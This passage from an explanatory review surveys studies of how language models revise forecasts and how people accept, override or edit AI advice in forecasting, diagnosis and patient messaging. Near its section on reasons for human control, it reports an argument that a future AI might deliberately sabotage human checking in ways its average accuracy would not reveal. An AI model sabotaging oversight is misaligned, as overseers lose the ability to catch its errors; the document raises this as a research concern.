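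Stronger entrenchment correlated with worse Brier scores, which suggests that the models weren't just correcting forecasts that had started too close to 50%. But the forecasts were poor in any case, since even with a slope of zero, the fitted Brier score was only slightly better than the 0.25 that always answering 50% would score. The study tested how models revise forecasts after their own reasoning, not after incoming news.

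### Updating on news

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, tested how models revise forecasts in response to news. They paired questions from the forecasting site Metaculus with related news items, producing 1,613 pairs. Small open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, forecast each question with and without the news. The researchers compared the change in each model's forecast with the change in the human crowd's, because a sensible update can still look bad after an unlikely outcome.

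The models responded too little. The best one matched the crowd's direction (up, down or unchanged) only 35% of the time, and the models' forecasts were further from the crowd's after the news than before it. The scale may explain part of this, because the models answered in whole numbers from 1 to 10 and couldn't express a change of three percentage points, while even a tiny move by the crowd counted. When Yuan and colleagues asked only which way the news should move the forecast, the best model was right 49% of the time. Giving that model all the earlier news as well lowered this to 44%.

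Another weakness is that the researchers picked the news article most similar to a comment on the site, which may not be what changed the crowd's forecast.

Larger models can also be too cautious. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that models given both news sources and market prices usually stayed less certain than the market about events that did happen. Better research may improve forecasts more than better updating. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) cites earlier work in which searching for news made a model's forecasts worse, but finds that more advanced search is critical to accuracy in many markets.

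### Forecasts that change during research

Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, tracked a model's forecasts as it searched the web. From time to time the model writes a "belief state", a summary of its current probability, its evidence and the questions it has yet to answer. The software then deletes the raw search results, and the model continues from the summary.

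The researchers trained the same 35-billion-parameter model with two kinds of reinforcement learning, PPO and GRPO. Another model supplied the reward by grading the quality of the research without knowing the outcome. These are the Brier scores of the first and last belief states (lower is better):

| Questions | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench (229) | 0.200 → 0.160 | 0.176 → 0.183 |
| FutureX (53) | 0.153 → 0.133 | 0.121 → 0.116 |
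| Polymarket (126) | 0.177 → 0.147 | 0.187 → 0.153 |

Forecasts improved in five of the six cases. With PPO, the scores hardly changed over the last quarter of the belief states, so the late research did little to improve the forecasts.

The exception is GRPO on ForecastBench, where average confidence (the probability given to the likelier side) rose from 69.8% to 74.9% while the Brier score worsened from 0.176 to 0.183. A calibrated forecaster who became that much more confident should have become more accurate. The worsening is small and could be chance, and the model's final forecasts scored 0.176 again.

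Two cases illustrate the useful revisions. Asked whether Airbnb's stock would reach $188 in a certain week, the PPO model found a reported high of $189.33 and answered 98%. It then found that only prices after the market's creation counted, and lowered its forecast to 45%. The stock didn't reach $188 in that period. The GRPO model gave a 4% chance that the word "leprechaun" would occur in a television episode, then found that a main character was half leprechaun and raised its forecast to 95%. The word did occur.

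In both cases, though, the agent had seen the betting market's price. Market prices scored 0.134 on the Polymarket questions, better than every model tested, so an agent could improve a forecast by moving toward the price without judging the evidence any better. A stricter test would hide the price and compare the final forecast with the average of several forecasts made from scratch using the same total compute.

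### Allowing for the starting forecast

In the table above, PPO's score on FutureX improved by 0.020 and GRPO's by only 0.005. But GRPO started with a better score than PPO finished with, so it had less room to improve. PPO's larger gain therefore may not mean that it makes a model better at updating.

*Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (Jenkins and Cardei, 2026) shows that a model's first forecast limits how well it can score on a common test of updating. The model forecasts a question four times, first with no evidence and then with three increasingly detailed briefings. The researchers fit a line through the four probabilities it gives to what actually happened and use the slope to measure how well it updates. If the forecasts never move away from the truth, the slope can't exceed 0.4 × (1 − a), where a is the first of those probabilities. A model that starts at 50% can therefore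 reach a slope of 0.20, but one that starts at 90% can reach only 0.04, however well it uses the evidence.

They suggest dividing the slope by this limit, which gives the share of the available room that the model used. They also recommend controlling for the first forecast's accuracy. In their data from seven models and 40 questions, this control roughly tripled the estimated link between early movement toward the truth and the final Brier score. Some of that link is expected, because a forecast on the right side at the third step will usually still be there at the fourth.

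Whether the model writing the briefings knew the outcome matters even more. The seven forecasting models used an average of 34% of their room to improve when it knew, and 8.5% when it didn't. This gap appeared even though the writing model was told not to reveal the outcome, and a check found explicit leaks in under 2% of cases. Hindsight may not explain the whole gap, because briefings written without the outcome may also have been less informative. With those briefings, the slopes were too small to rank the models.

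### Planners' habits in models

Planners' worst changes came from optimism, and many models are optimistic too. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) asked 16 models for the chance that a plan would succeed and, separately, for the chance that it would fail. The two should add up to 100%. Fourteen models leaned toward success, by 4 to 17 points, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned toward failure. The scenarios were invented and had no outcomes, and it is still unclear whether such models raise sales forecasts too far. Kwon and colleagues don't report upward and downward changes separately.

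Models also repeatedly update in the wrong direction. Cho and Koshiyama tested five models and found that 27% to 47% of responses moved against the evidence.

People tend to overreact to forecast errors when sales are stable and underreact when the underlying level of sales is shifting. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) repeats an experiment on this with older GPT models. In the stable condition, the models should have ignored the latest error, but they adjusted their next forecast by 8% to 16% of it. In the unstable condition, they should have adjusted by 94% of the error but adjusted by only 20% to 33%. In *Large Language Newsvendor* (2025), where models decide how much stock to order, GPT-4o almost always moved its order toward recent demand after a large error. After small errors in one high-profit setting, it moved away from recent demand 83% of the time.

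The positive slopes that He and colleagues found also resemble the planners' tendency to follow one change with another in the same direction, although the researchers measured models' reasoning about a single question and the planners made their changes over months.

These studies don't test whether a model's large changes are more reliable than its small ones, whether it confuses a sales forecast with a safe level of stock, or whether it reacts more strongly to errors in a forecast labeled as AI-generated. *The Forecast Critic* (2025) has a useful design for studying needless changes. It shows a model past promotions that did or didn't raise sales, along with a forecast for the next promotion, and asks whether the forecast is reasonable. A model that expects every promotion to raise sales would fail when the earlier ones had no effect.

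## Trials of people who accept or override a model's advice

Company records don't show what a planner would have forecast without the software, but a trial can. Researchers randomly assign some people to work alone and others to work with a model, and give everyone the same cases. They often run the model by itself as well. Each of these groups is called an arm, and the scores from the person-only and model-only arms are the ones that people working with the model have to beat.

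Some trials give people access to the model and score their final answers. In others, people answer first, see the model's advice, and then keep or change their answer, so researchers can see who followed good advice and who followed bad advice. But comparing answers before and after the advice also credits the model with corrections that people would have made on a second look without it.

### The average of 106 experiments

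Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 106 experiments dating from January 2020 to June 2023. Each included scores for people alone, AI alone and the two together. To combine different kinds of score, they used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Person with AI, against person alone | +0.64 |
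| Person with AI, against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where the person was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than the person | −0.54 |
| The same, in decision tasks | −0.27 |
| The same, in creation tasks | +0.19 |

The gain in creation tasks could be chance, since it rests on only 34 results.

When the AI was better than people, people with its advice beat people alone by 0.74 and trailed the AI by 0.54, so the advice closed a little more than half of the gap. When people were better, following the AI indiscriminately would have lowered their scores, so the gain of 0.46 suggests that they chose fairly well when to follow its advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging advice about it, which would explain the contrast between the bird pictures and the hotel reviews described earlier.

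Results varied so much between experiments that the averages are a poor guide to any one case. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the pairs, because the better of two measured scores tends to be inflated by luck. Most of these experiments predate modern chatbots.

### Doctors with a language model

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial from late 2023 in which 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 alongside their usual references, and the other half had only the references. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), which is consistent with either some harm or a useful gain.

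GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, and the researchers estimated that it scored 16 points higher than doctors working without it. That estimate is imprecise (the confidence interval runs from 2 to 30 points) because it rests on three GPT-4 answers to each of six cases. The scoring may also have favored the model. Of the 19 points available for each case, 15 were for listing three plausible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, and four were for the final diagnosis and next steps. A model can write complete lists in seconds, while a doctor with about ten minutes per case may leave out what seems obvious.

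GPT-4 also had a carefully developed prompt in this comparison, while the doctors had to write their own. Of the 50 doctors, 29 had never used a language model or used one less than once a month.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested a more structured procedure with 70 doctors, using the same cases and scoring. A customized version of GPT-4 analyzed each case, compared its analysis with the doctor's, and critiqued both. Doctors who saw the model's analysis before answering scored 85% on average. Those who answered first and then saw it scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors using only their usual resources scored 75%. The model alone scored 90% according to the paper's summary, but 87% according to its results section.

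The 75% is what one group of doctors scored on their first answers, before they saw the model's analysis. Their rise to 82% therefore includes any gain that a second look alone would have produced. The 85% is more reliable because it comes from different doctors, whom the researchers had assigned at random.

The new procedure may not explain why these doctors gained more than those in the 2024 trial, because they also used generative AI more often. About 39% used it at least weekly, compared with 16% of the earlier group.

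The procedure also failed to keep the two opinions independent. Some doctors saw the model's analysis before forming their own view. When the doctor answered first, the model was supposed to analyze the case before considering that answer, but it seems to have copied from it. In a sample of cases, the model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the model hadn't seen a doctor's answer. A doctor could easily mistake this overlap for independent confirmation.

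Seeing the model's analysis sometimes lowered doctors' scores. On the four points for the final diagnosis and next steps, scores rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

GPT-4 also seems to help with treatment decisions. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* describes a trial with 92 doctors. Mitchell (2025) reports in *Better Together* that the doctors with the chatbot made safer decisions but spent more time on each case.

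In a trial with a newer model, doctors who saw the model's suggestions were much more accurate than doctors without AI, but much less accurate than the model alone. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists, difficult cases with no list of options. Doctors could name three diagnoses, and an answer counted as right if it included the correct one. Doctors without AI were right in 37.2% of cases. Those who answered, saw suggestions from GPT-5 and then answered again were right in 57.5%, and GPT-5 alone was right in 77.1%.

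Before seeing the suggestions, though, the doctors in the AI group were right only 25.4% of the time, well below the group without AI. They may have been weaker by chance or tried less hard because they knew help was coming. The before-and-after gain of 32 points therefore probably overstates the effect, and the 20-point difference between the groups is a better estimate.

GPT-5 had the right diagnosis in 178 of the cases that doctors first got wrong, and the doctors corrected their answers in 85 of them (48%). One of 69 right answers became wrong after an incorrect suggestion, but this doesn't show how well the doctors resisted bad advice, because the 69 seem to be nearly all of the group's right first answers, including those where GPT-5 was also right.

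| Trial | Doctors without the model | Doctors with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, doctor sees GPT-4's analysis first | 75% | 85% | 90% |
| Everett and colleagues, doctor answers first | 75% | 82% | 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

The model alone had the highest score in every row, though in the trial by Everett and colleagues its lead over the assisted doctors could be due to chance. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed such trials in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* and also found that doctors with a model did not always do better than the model alone.

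### Advice with reasons

If doctors reject good advice because they can't tell that it is good, an explanation might help. Vaccaro and colleagues found no average benefit from explanations, but Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, found that the format mattered. They had 101 radiologists diagnose 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. One group had no help, and three groups saw advice from GPT-4 in different forms:

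| Form of advice | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no help | Agreed with GPT-4 when it was right | Agreed with GPT-4 when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

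The ranges depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was also correct. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was too large to put down to chance.

Radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning agreed with its wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw almost no explanation, although Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists spot mistakes. The difference was clearer between the reasoning and the list of five diagnoses, which may have made radiologists less likely to think of others.

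Part of the gain also came from better advice, since asking GPT-4 to reason step by step made it right on one more case out of 20. When the researchers kept only the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in all three formats, the reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. Dropping cases weakens the test, so this result casts some doubt on the benefit but doesn't refute it. GPT-4 alone again beat every group.

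### Forecasters with a good or bad assistant

In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024), 991 people forecast six numbers, such as the dollar-ruble exchange rate at the end of 2023, each with a language-model assistant. One group had GPT-4 Turbo with instructions based on the habits of very accurate forecasters. Another had the same model instructed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar things have happened before). The control group had an older, weaker model instructed not to give forecasts.

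The average error, in standardized units, was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the good assistant and 0.64 with the deliberately poor one. Both assistants seemed to reduce the error, by 24% and 28% respectively. One question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, strongly affected the comparison between them. Without it, the good assistant reduced the error by 41% and the poor one by 29%.

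It is surprising that the poor assistant helped people, given how inaccurate its own forecasts were. When the researchers asked it for forecasts directly, its figure for the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea was 471% too high, and its other errors ranged from 13% to 322%. People may have ignored its worst suggestions. It may also have given them a rough idea of the scale of unfamiliar quantities, such as the number of commercial flights in a day. Before the researchers trimmed extreme answers, errors on some questions differed between groups by up to a factor of a thousand.

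The trial can't separate these explanations, and it had no group that worked without a model. The weaker model may have helped the control group a little or wasted their time, so the effect of an assistant compared with no assistant could be larger or smaller than 24%. People also didn't record a forecast before consulting the assistant, so we can't tell how many good and bad suggestions they accepted.

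### Rejecting good advice and accepting bad

Under-reliance means rejecting correct advice, and over-reliance means accepting wrong advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) measured both by combining ten datasets, which together contain more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting fake videos and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. Much of the advice came from systems that aren't language models, such as the simple word-counting program that gave advice about hotel reviews.

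The AI was right 77% of the time. In 21% of all cases, it was right and the person's own judgment was wrong, and people then adopted its answer only 34% of the time. In 13% of cases, the AI was wrong and the person was right, and people kept their own answer 80% of the time. The effect on accuracy is roughly:

| Case | Share of all cases | What people did | Effect compared with person alone | Effect compared with AI alone |
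|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, person wrong | 21% | adopted the AI's answer in 34% | +7.1 points | −13.9 points |
| AI wrong, person right | 13% | kept their own answer in 80% | −2.6 points | +10.4 points |
| Net | | | +4.5 points | −3.5 points |

These figures are approximate because they come from multiplying averages from very different datasets. They fit the pattern in the medical trials, where people did better with advice but still worse than the model. People overrode the AI in about 24% of all cases and were right in 43% of those, less than the half they needed to improve on the AI's accuracy.

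People were somewhat able to tell good advice from bad, since they accepted 34% of the right answers that contradicted them and only 20% of the wrong ones. But they were reluctant to change their answers in either case. If they had accepted half of the right answers and still only 20% of the wrong ones, they would have matched the AI.

Berger and colleagues distinguish between two problems with different remedies. People who can't tell good advice from bad need better evidence about each case, while those who reject too much advice may only need to know that the AI is usually right. In the hotel-review data, people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so accepting more advice would have helped a lot. In the book-review data, people were slightly more accurate than the AI (88% against 84%), so accepting more advice would have helped little unless they also became better at choosing which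 advice to accept.

In some settings, people instead accept too much advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists scored 82.3% and 45.5%. These drops overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, since correct ones presumably raised scores above what the radiologists would have achieved alone. Even so, 19.8% is very low for trained readers and hard to explain without over-reliance.

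### A second person instead of advice

Berger and colleagues propose not showing people the advice. A person and the AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if not, a second person who hasn't seen either answer breaks the tie.

An alternative to giving people a model's advice is to combine the AI's answer with the answers of two people who haven't seen it. In a test that recombined the answers of people who had worked without advice, this was more accurate than giving advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 points and by 4.45 points overall. When the AI was right and the first person was wrong, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time, about twice as often as people accepted such advice. The method's weakness is that people and AI tend to find the same cases hard. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person rejected the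 AI's answer only 47% of the time, while people who saw that answer as advice rejected it 80% of the time.

By the same rough arithmetic as before, the procedure loses 29% of the 21 points where the AI was right and gains 47% of the 13 points where it was wrong. Each amount is about 6.1 points, so on average the procedure does roughly as well as the AI alone. It can still be useful where a person must approve every decision, since people given only the AI's advice did about 3.5 points worse than the AI.

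It also needs more labor, because a second person had to judge between 22% and 49% of the cases, depending on the dataset. Berger and colleagues didn't report a comparison with an advice procedure given the same extra labor, such as one that asks a second advised person about the hardest cases. Some of the 4.45 points could therefore come from having more people rather than from keeping their judgments independent.

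The procedure's accuracy depends heavily on who breaks the ties. In the five datasets where the same people worked with and without advice, the least accurate third gained about 17 points over advice when one of the most accurate third broke their ties. With a tiebreaker from the least accurate third, the procedure did slightly worse than advice. A hospital could therefore have junior doctors judge every case and ask a senior doctor only about disagreements. The procedure works badly if nobody is good at the task. On the hotel reviews, where people's accuracy was close to chance, some forms of advice with explanations beat it.

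### People for the cases where the model is unsure

Asking people only about cases where the model is likely to be wrong takes less of their time. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. The task was to judge whether each sentence was factually accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web and judged each sentence up to 50 times. Its answer was the most common judgment, and its confidence was the share of attempts that agreed with that answer.

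The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for people working alone and 80.6% for a majority vote among several people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the majority vote for those sentences and the AI's answer for the rest raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%.

The gain is small because people decided only 15% of the sentences, and an advantage of 10.8 points on those adds about 1.6 points overall. The researchers chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences on which they measured the result. This slightly inflates the result, but a range of other cutoffs also beat the AI alone.

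Jain and colleagues then gave people different parts of the AI's work to help with the uncertain sentences. Showing its reasoning and verdicts made people more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong, so there was no reliable gain overall. Showing only the search results and quotations from web pages raised individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right, and did not measurably reduce it when the AI was wrong (64.0%, against 61.5% without help). With this help, the majority vote's accuracy on the 280 sentences rose to 84.5%, and overall accuracy rose to 91.3%.

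The web pages are a form of external feedback, which people could use without having to decide whether to trust the AI's verdict. But as people got more practice at checking facts, their accuracy without help across all the sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the quotations no longer helped them. Showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence then made them less accurate than giving them no help. Assigning uncertain cases to people still worked, with an overall accuracy of 90.3%.

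This procedure depends on the AI knowing when it is likely to be wrong. If it is confidently wrong, nobody will check.

### Training, realism and newer models

Doctors may do better with a language model if they are trained to use AI. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial by Qazi and colleagues in a lower-middle-income country, where doctors took a course on using AI. Those with a language model then scored 71.4%, against 42.6% for the comparison group. This is the largest gain in any of these medical trials, but the trial doesn't show how much of it came from the course rather than the model.

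A more serious objection is that the cases were artificial. Someone had already examined the patient, ordered tests and written up the relevant facts, so the model alone started with information it couldn't have gathered itself. Its lead on written cases doesn't mean it would do better than a doctor in practice, where patients may be confused, leave things out or have several illnesses.

More realistic studies still find that doctors gain from advice, but they provide less information about how the model performs alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 65% of simulated consultations without AI and 75% with it. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) reports that, in a large trial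 in ordinary clinics, the tool improved clinicians' decisions but did not significantly change short-term patient outcomes. Many of the better decisions may not affect patients' health that soon, or the trial may have missed a small effect.

The models in several of these trials are also old. Newer ones give better advice, but people won't necessarily add anything to it. For example, a better model might lower the share of cases where only the person was right from 13% to 5%, and raise the share where only the model was right from 21% to 25%. If people still accepted and rejected advice at the same rates, their overrides would leave them 12.5 points below the model alone, instead of 3.5. In the kidney trial, the doctors finished about 20 points behind GPT-5. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* reports that advice from Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised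 senior doctors' accuracy from 58.7% to 83.3%, but the study had no control group to show how a second look alone would have changed accuracy.

### Reasons for human control other than accuracy

Some arguments for keeping a person in charge don't depend on the person making the answer more accurate. Berger and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act calls for human oversight in high-stakes uses, and that people, unlike programs, can be held responsible for a decision. The medical information service epocrates discusses a paper arguing that AI alone may soon provide better care than doctors on several mental tasks. It notes that payment systems have no category for care without a clinician, that liability and regulation are based on a human supervising, and that two of the paper's four authors have commercial interests in autonomous care.

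Most of the trials support giving people a model when the comparison is with a person working alone, which is the useful baseline in these settings. But a legal duty to supervise an AI is not evidence that the supervisor catches its mistakes.

Other arguments concern accuracy in situations that the trials don't cover. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (Toma and Yusupov, 2026) argues that AI is least reliable for unusual patients, who are rare in its training data, and that doctors who leave routine cases to it may lose the skill to handle the hard ones. Jain and colleagues argue that a future AI might deliberately sabotage the checking, which its average accuracy on ordinary cases wouldn't reveal. A human check that slightly lowers average accuracy could be justified if people can recognize a rare catastrophic error, but trials with a few dozen cases are too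 small to show whether they can.

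## People editing a model's drafts

A doctor who edits a letter drafted by a model has to check every claim in it and notice what it leaves out. The best-studied case is replies to patients. Nearly 90% of American health systems have an online portal where patients can ask about symptoms, medicines or test results. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes how these replies are drafted. A model writes a reply to the patient's message, often using parts of the medical record. A clinician (a doctor, nurse or other health professional) sees the message and the draft together, and either edits the draft or starts from a blank page before sending the reply.

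When clinicians edit a model's draft replies, the draft is the initial answer and the sent message is the revised one, but researchers usually have no answer key for scoring either. They can instead plant errors in the drafts or have other clinicians rate the replies.

### Planted errors

In a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, Joshua Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI drafts to edit and send. They had planted errors in four of the drafts. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one misspelled the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice on covid vaccination, one missed the urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

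Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians missed each error, according to epocrates, so they caught about a third of the errors. Only one physician corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% of physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. That is at most nine people per draft, so at least four others edited it but left the error in. Even so, 75% of the physicians said afterwards that the drafts were safe to use, and PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 90% called them trustworthy.

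All the physicians worked from drafts, so the simulation can't show how many would have missed the child's diabetes when writing their own reply. The number of missed errors also isn't a harm rate, because a physician could have added a mistake to one of the other 14 drafts. And physicians may take less care when no real patient is waiting. But ordinary practice could also be worse than the simulation because, as Biro and colleagues point out, people relax when most drafts are fine. More than one draft in five was faulty here, so if errors are rarer in practice, physicians may be even less watchful.

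### The pull of the draft

In an earlier simulation, reported in *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), six cancer specialists answered invented patients' questions without a draft, then edited GPT-4's replies to the same questions until they were fit to send.

The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited replies 160. The drafts were less likely than the doctors' own replies to tell the patient to come in, and more likely to explain the condition or suggest self-care. The edited replies had a mix of content that was statistically indistinguishable from the drafts' and clearly different from the doctors' own replies. When doctors edited drafts instead of writing their own replies, their agreement with each other on content rose from 0.10 to 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

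Chen and colleagues suspect that the doctors adopted the model's judgment as well as its wording. That may be right, but a busy doctor who writes only 34 words leaves things out, and might sensibly keep useful advice that is already in the draft. Greater agreement doesn't settle the matter, since the doctors would also agree if they all accepted the same bad draft. They judged that the draft could cause severe harm in 11 of 156 assessments, and death in one, mostly because it was wrong about how urgent the problem was, and they may have missed other dangers.

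### Editing compared with writing

In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine eye surgeons in India answer 144 questions about cataract surgery. Three surgeons answered each question. One wrote from scratch, one edited a GPT-4o draft directly, and one told the model what to change. Two other surgeons from the group then rated each answer without knowing how its author had produced it.

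| | Writing from scratch | Editing the draft | Instructing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rated harmful, out of 144 | 14 | 7 | 5 |
| Share of drafts changed | | 23.6% | 35.4% |
| Average length, in characters | 90 | 335 | 352 |
| Average time, in seconds | 52 | 28 | 46 |

Surgeons' answers scored higher on accuracy, completeness and safety when they used a draft, in either of the two ways, than when they wrote from scratch. But in the direct-editing condition, more than three quarters of the final answers were unedited drafts, so the comparison mostly shows that GPT-4o's answers scored better than the very short ones surgeons wrote themselves. Nobody rated the original drafts separately, so we can't tell whether the surgeons' changes improved them.

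Some of the changes clearly made the answers more accurate. For example, the model answered no when asked whether surgeons put a needle in the eye during the operation, and one surgeon corrected this to yes. Other changes replaced dollars with rupees or added advice about dust and sunlight. The researchers hadn't specified in their prompt that the patients were in India, so a better prompt might have made some of these edits unnecessary.

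The surgeons also left in advice they disagreed with. One would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but kept the draft's advice to wait one week because it was "not completely wrong". Editing could also introduce faults. Nine of the directly edited answers contained clumsy phrasing or mistakes in grammar or punctuation, and the model sometimes deleted the wrong sentence when a surgeon asked it to remove one.

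In a study by Tailor and colleagues, summarized by Hu and colleagues, retina specialists rated the answers that experts, several chatbots, and experts working with GPT-4 gave to 21 questions. The answers from experts working with GPT-4 received the best ratings for overall quality. This suggests that the experts and the model did better together than either did alone, which was rare in the trials of diagnostic advice. However, 21 questions is a small test, and a quality rating is not a count of errors.

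### How often clinicians use drafts

Hospitals that use these systems rarely check whether the sent replies are right, but they do record what clinicians click on and how long they take. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* describes ten months of such records from New York, covering more than 55,000 messages. Clinicians started from the draft 19.4% of the time. Hu and colleagues' review lists similar rates of 12%, 17.5% and 20% elsewhere in the United States.

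In New York, clinicians who started from a draft took a median of 331 seconds to reply, compared with 355 for those who started from scratch. But clinicians chose when to use the drafts and may have used them for easier messages. The 24-second difference also excludes time spent reading drafts they didn't use. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that clinicians never answered, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025).

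Tai-Seale and colleagues, whose study is also in Hu and colleagues' review, gave groups of physicians access to drafts at different times, which reduces the problem of choice. Physicians with access spent longer reading, took no less time to reply, and sent longer messages.

How often clinicians use drafts depends on what counts as use. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, studied 919 replies by 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital. The clinicians started from the draft in 58% of cases, nearly three times the New York rate. But by the study's main measure of word overlap, only 43% of those replies, or about a quarter of all replies, kept more than a tenth of the draft.

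That figure depends on how overlap is measured. Replies that had discarded nearly all of the draft by the first measure still shared a median of 58% of their words with it by a second. The first measure gives much lower scores when the draft and reply differ in length, so some short replies classed as new may have been drafts that clinicians had cut down.

When the Dutch clinicians kept a draft, they spent less time writing (a median of 74 seconds, against 88 for a blank reply) but more time reading before they began (53 seconds against 34). The total time was about the same, at 153 seconds with a draft and 157 without.

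Deployed systems also differ from the simulations in how often drafts go out unchanged. In the American system with the 17.5% use rate, clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing, while the eye surgeons left most of theirs unchanged. Real messages often depend on what the clinician knows about the patient, and a clinician who dislikes a draft can ignore it. The low rate might mean clinicians are careful, the drafts are poor, or both.

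### What edit distance measures

Many studies also report edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the draft into the sent message. It measures effort reasonably well but accuracy badly. Correcting the misspelled medicine in Biro and colleagues' simulation might take one letter, while making a greeting warmer might take 20 words. The physicians who sent the diabetes draft untouched had an edit distance of zero, the same as for a perfect draft, so a hospital that tracked only edits would have counted its most dangerous message as a success.

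Clinicians' estimates of editing effort have a similar weakness. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026) compared drafts from two newer systems with those from Epic, a medical-record software company, on 51 messages. Clinicians thought the newer drafts would need less editing. The largest improvements were in completeness and empathy, with smaller differences in correctness.

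*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) shows how much edit distance depends on who is editing. The researchers had 146,000 conversations from a rural American hospital system and used 144,000 of them to train models. They then generated drafts for test sets of 100 to 300 messages and compared the drafts with replies that clinicians had written without seeing one. The hospital didn't allow the models to answer live messages, although Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* presents the work as a study of a portal that uses AI to draft replies.

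A program matched the sentences in each draft with those in the clinician's reply to estimate how much of the draft the clinician would have kept and how much of the reply the draft already contained. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the commercial models, these shares were 20% and 43%. Combining them gives a score of 0.26, which the researchers interpret as 26% less editing.

The human baseline was also low. When the researchers treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another, the score was 0.24, no better than Gemini's. Clinicians can answer the same message well in different ways, so a low score mostly shows that a draft differs from one person's reply and is weak evidence that the draft is wrong.

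In Dartmouth's example, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. Questions about symptoms appeared in 36% of clinicians' replies but only 2% of replies from models without special prompts or training. A clinician who edits the draft's advice sentence by sentence could easily forget to ask such a question.

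### Edits that add information

Clinicians also edit drafts that contain no mistake. AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the medical note. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, analyzed 30,000 consultations recorded by one such product. They estimate that in more than 45% of the notes clinicians edited, the clinician added something the model's input didn't support, such as a test result nobody had mentioned aloud.

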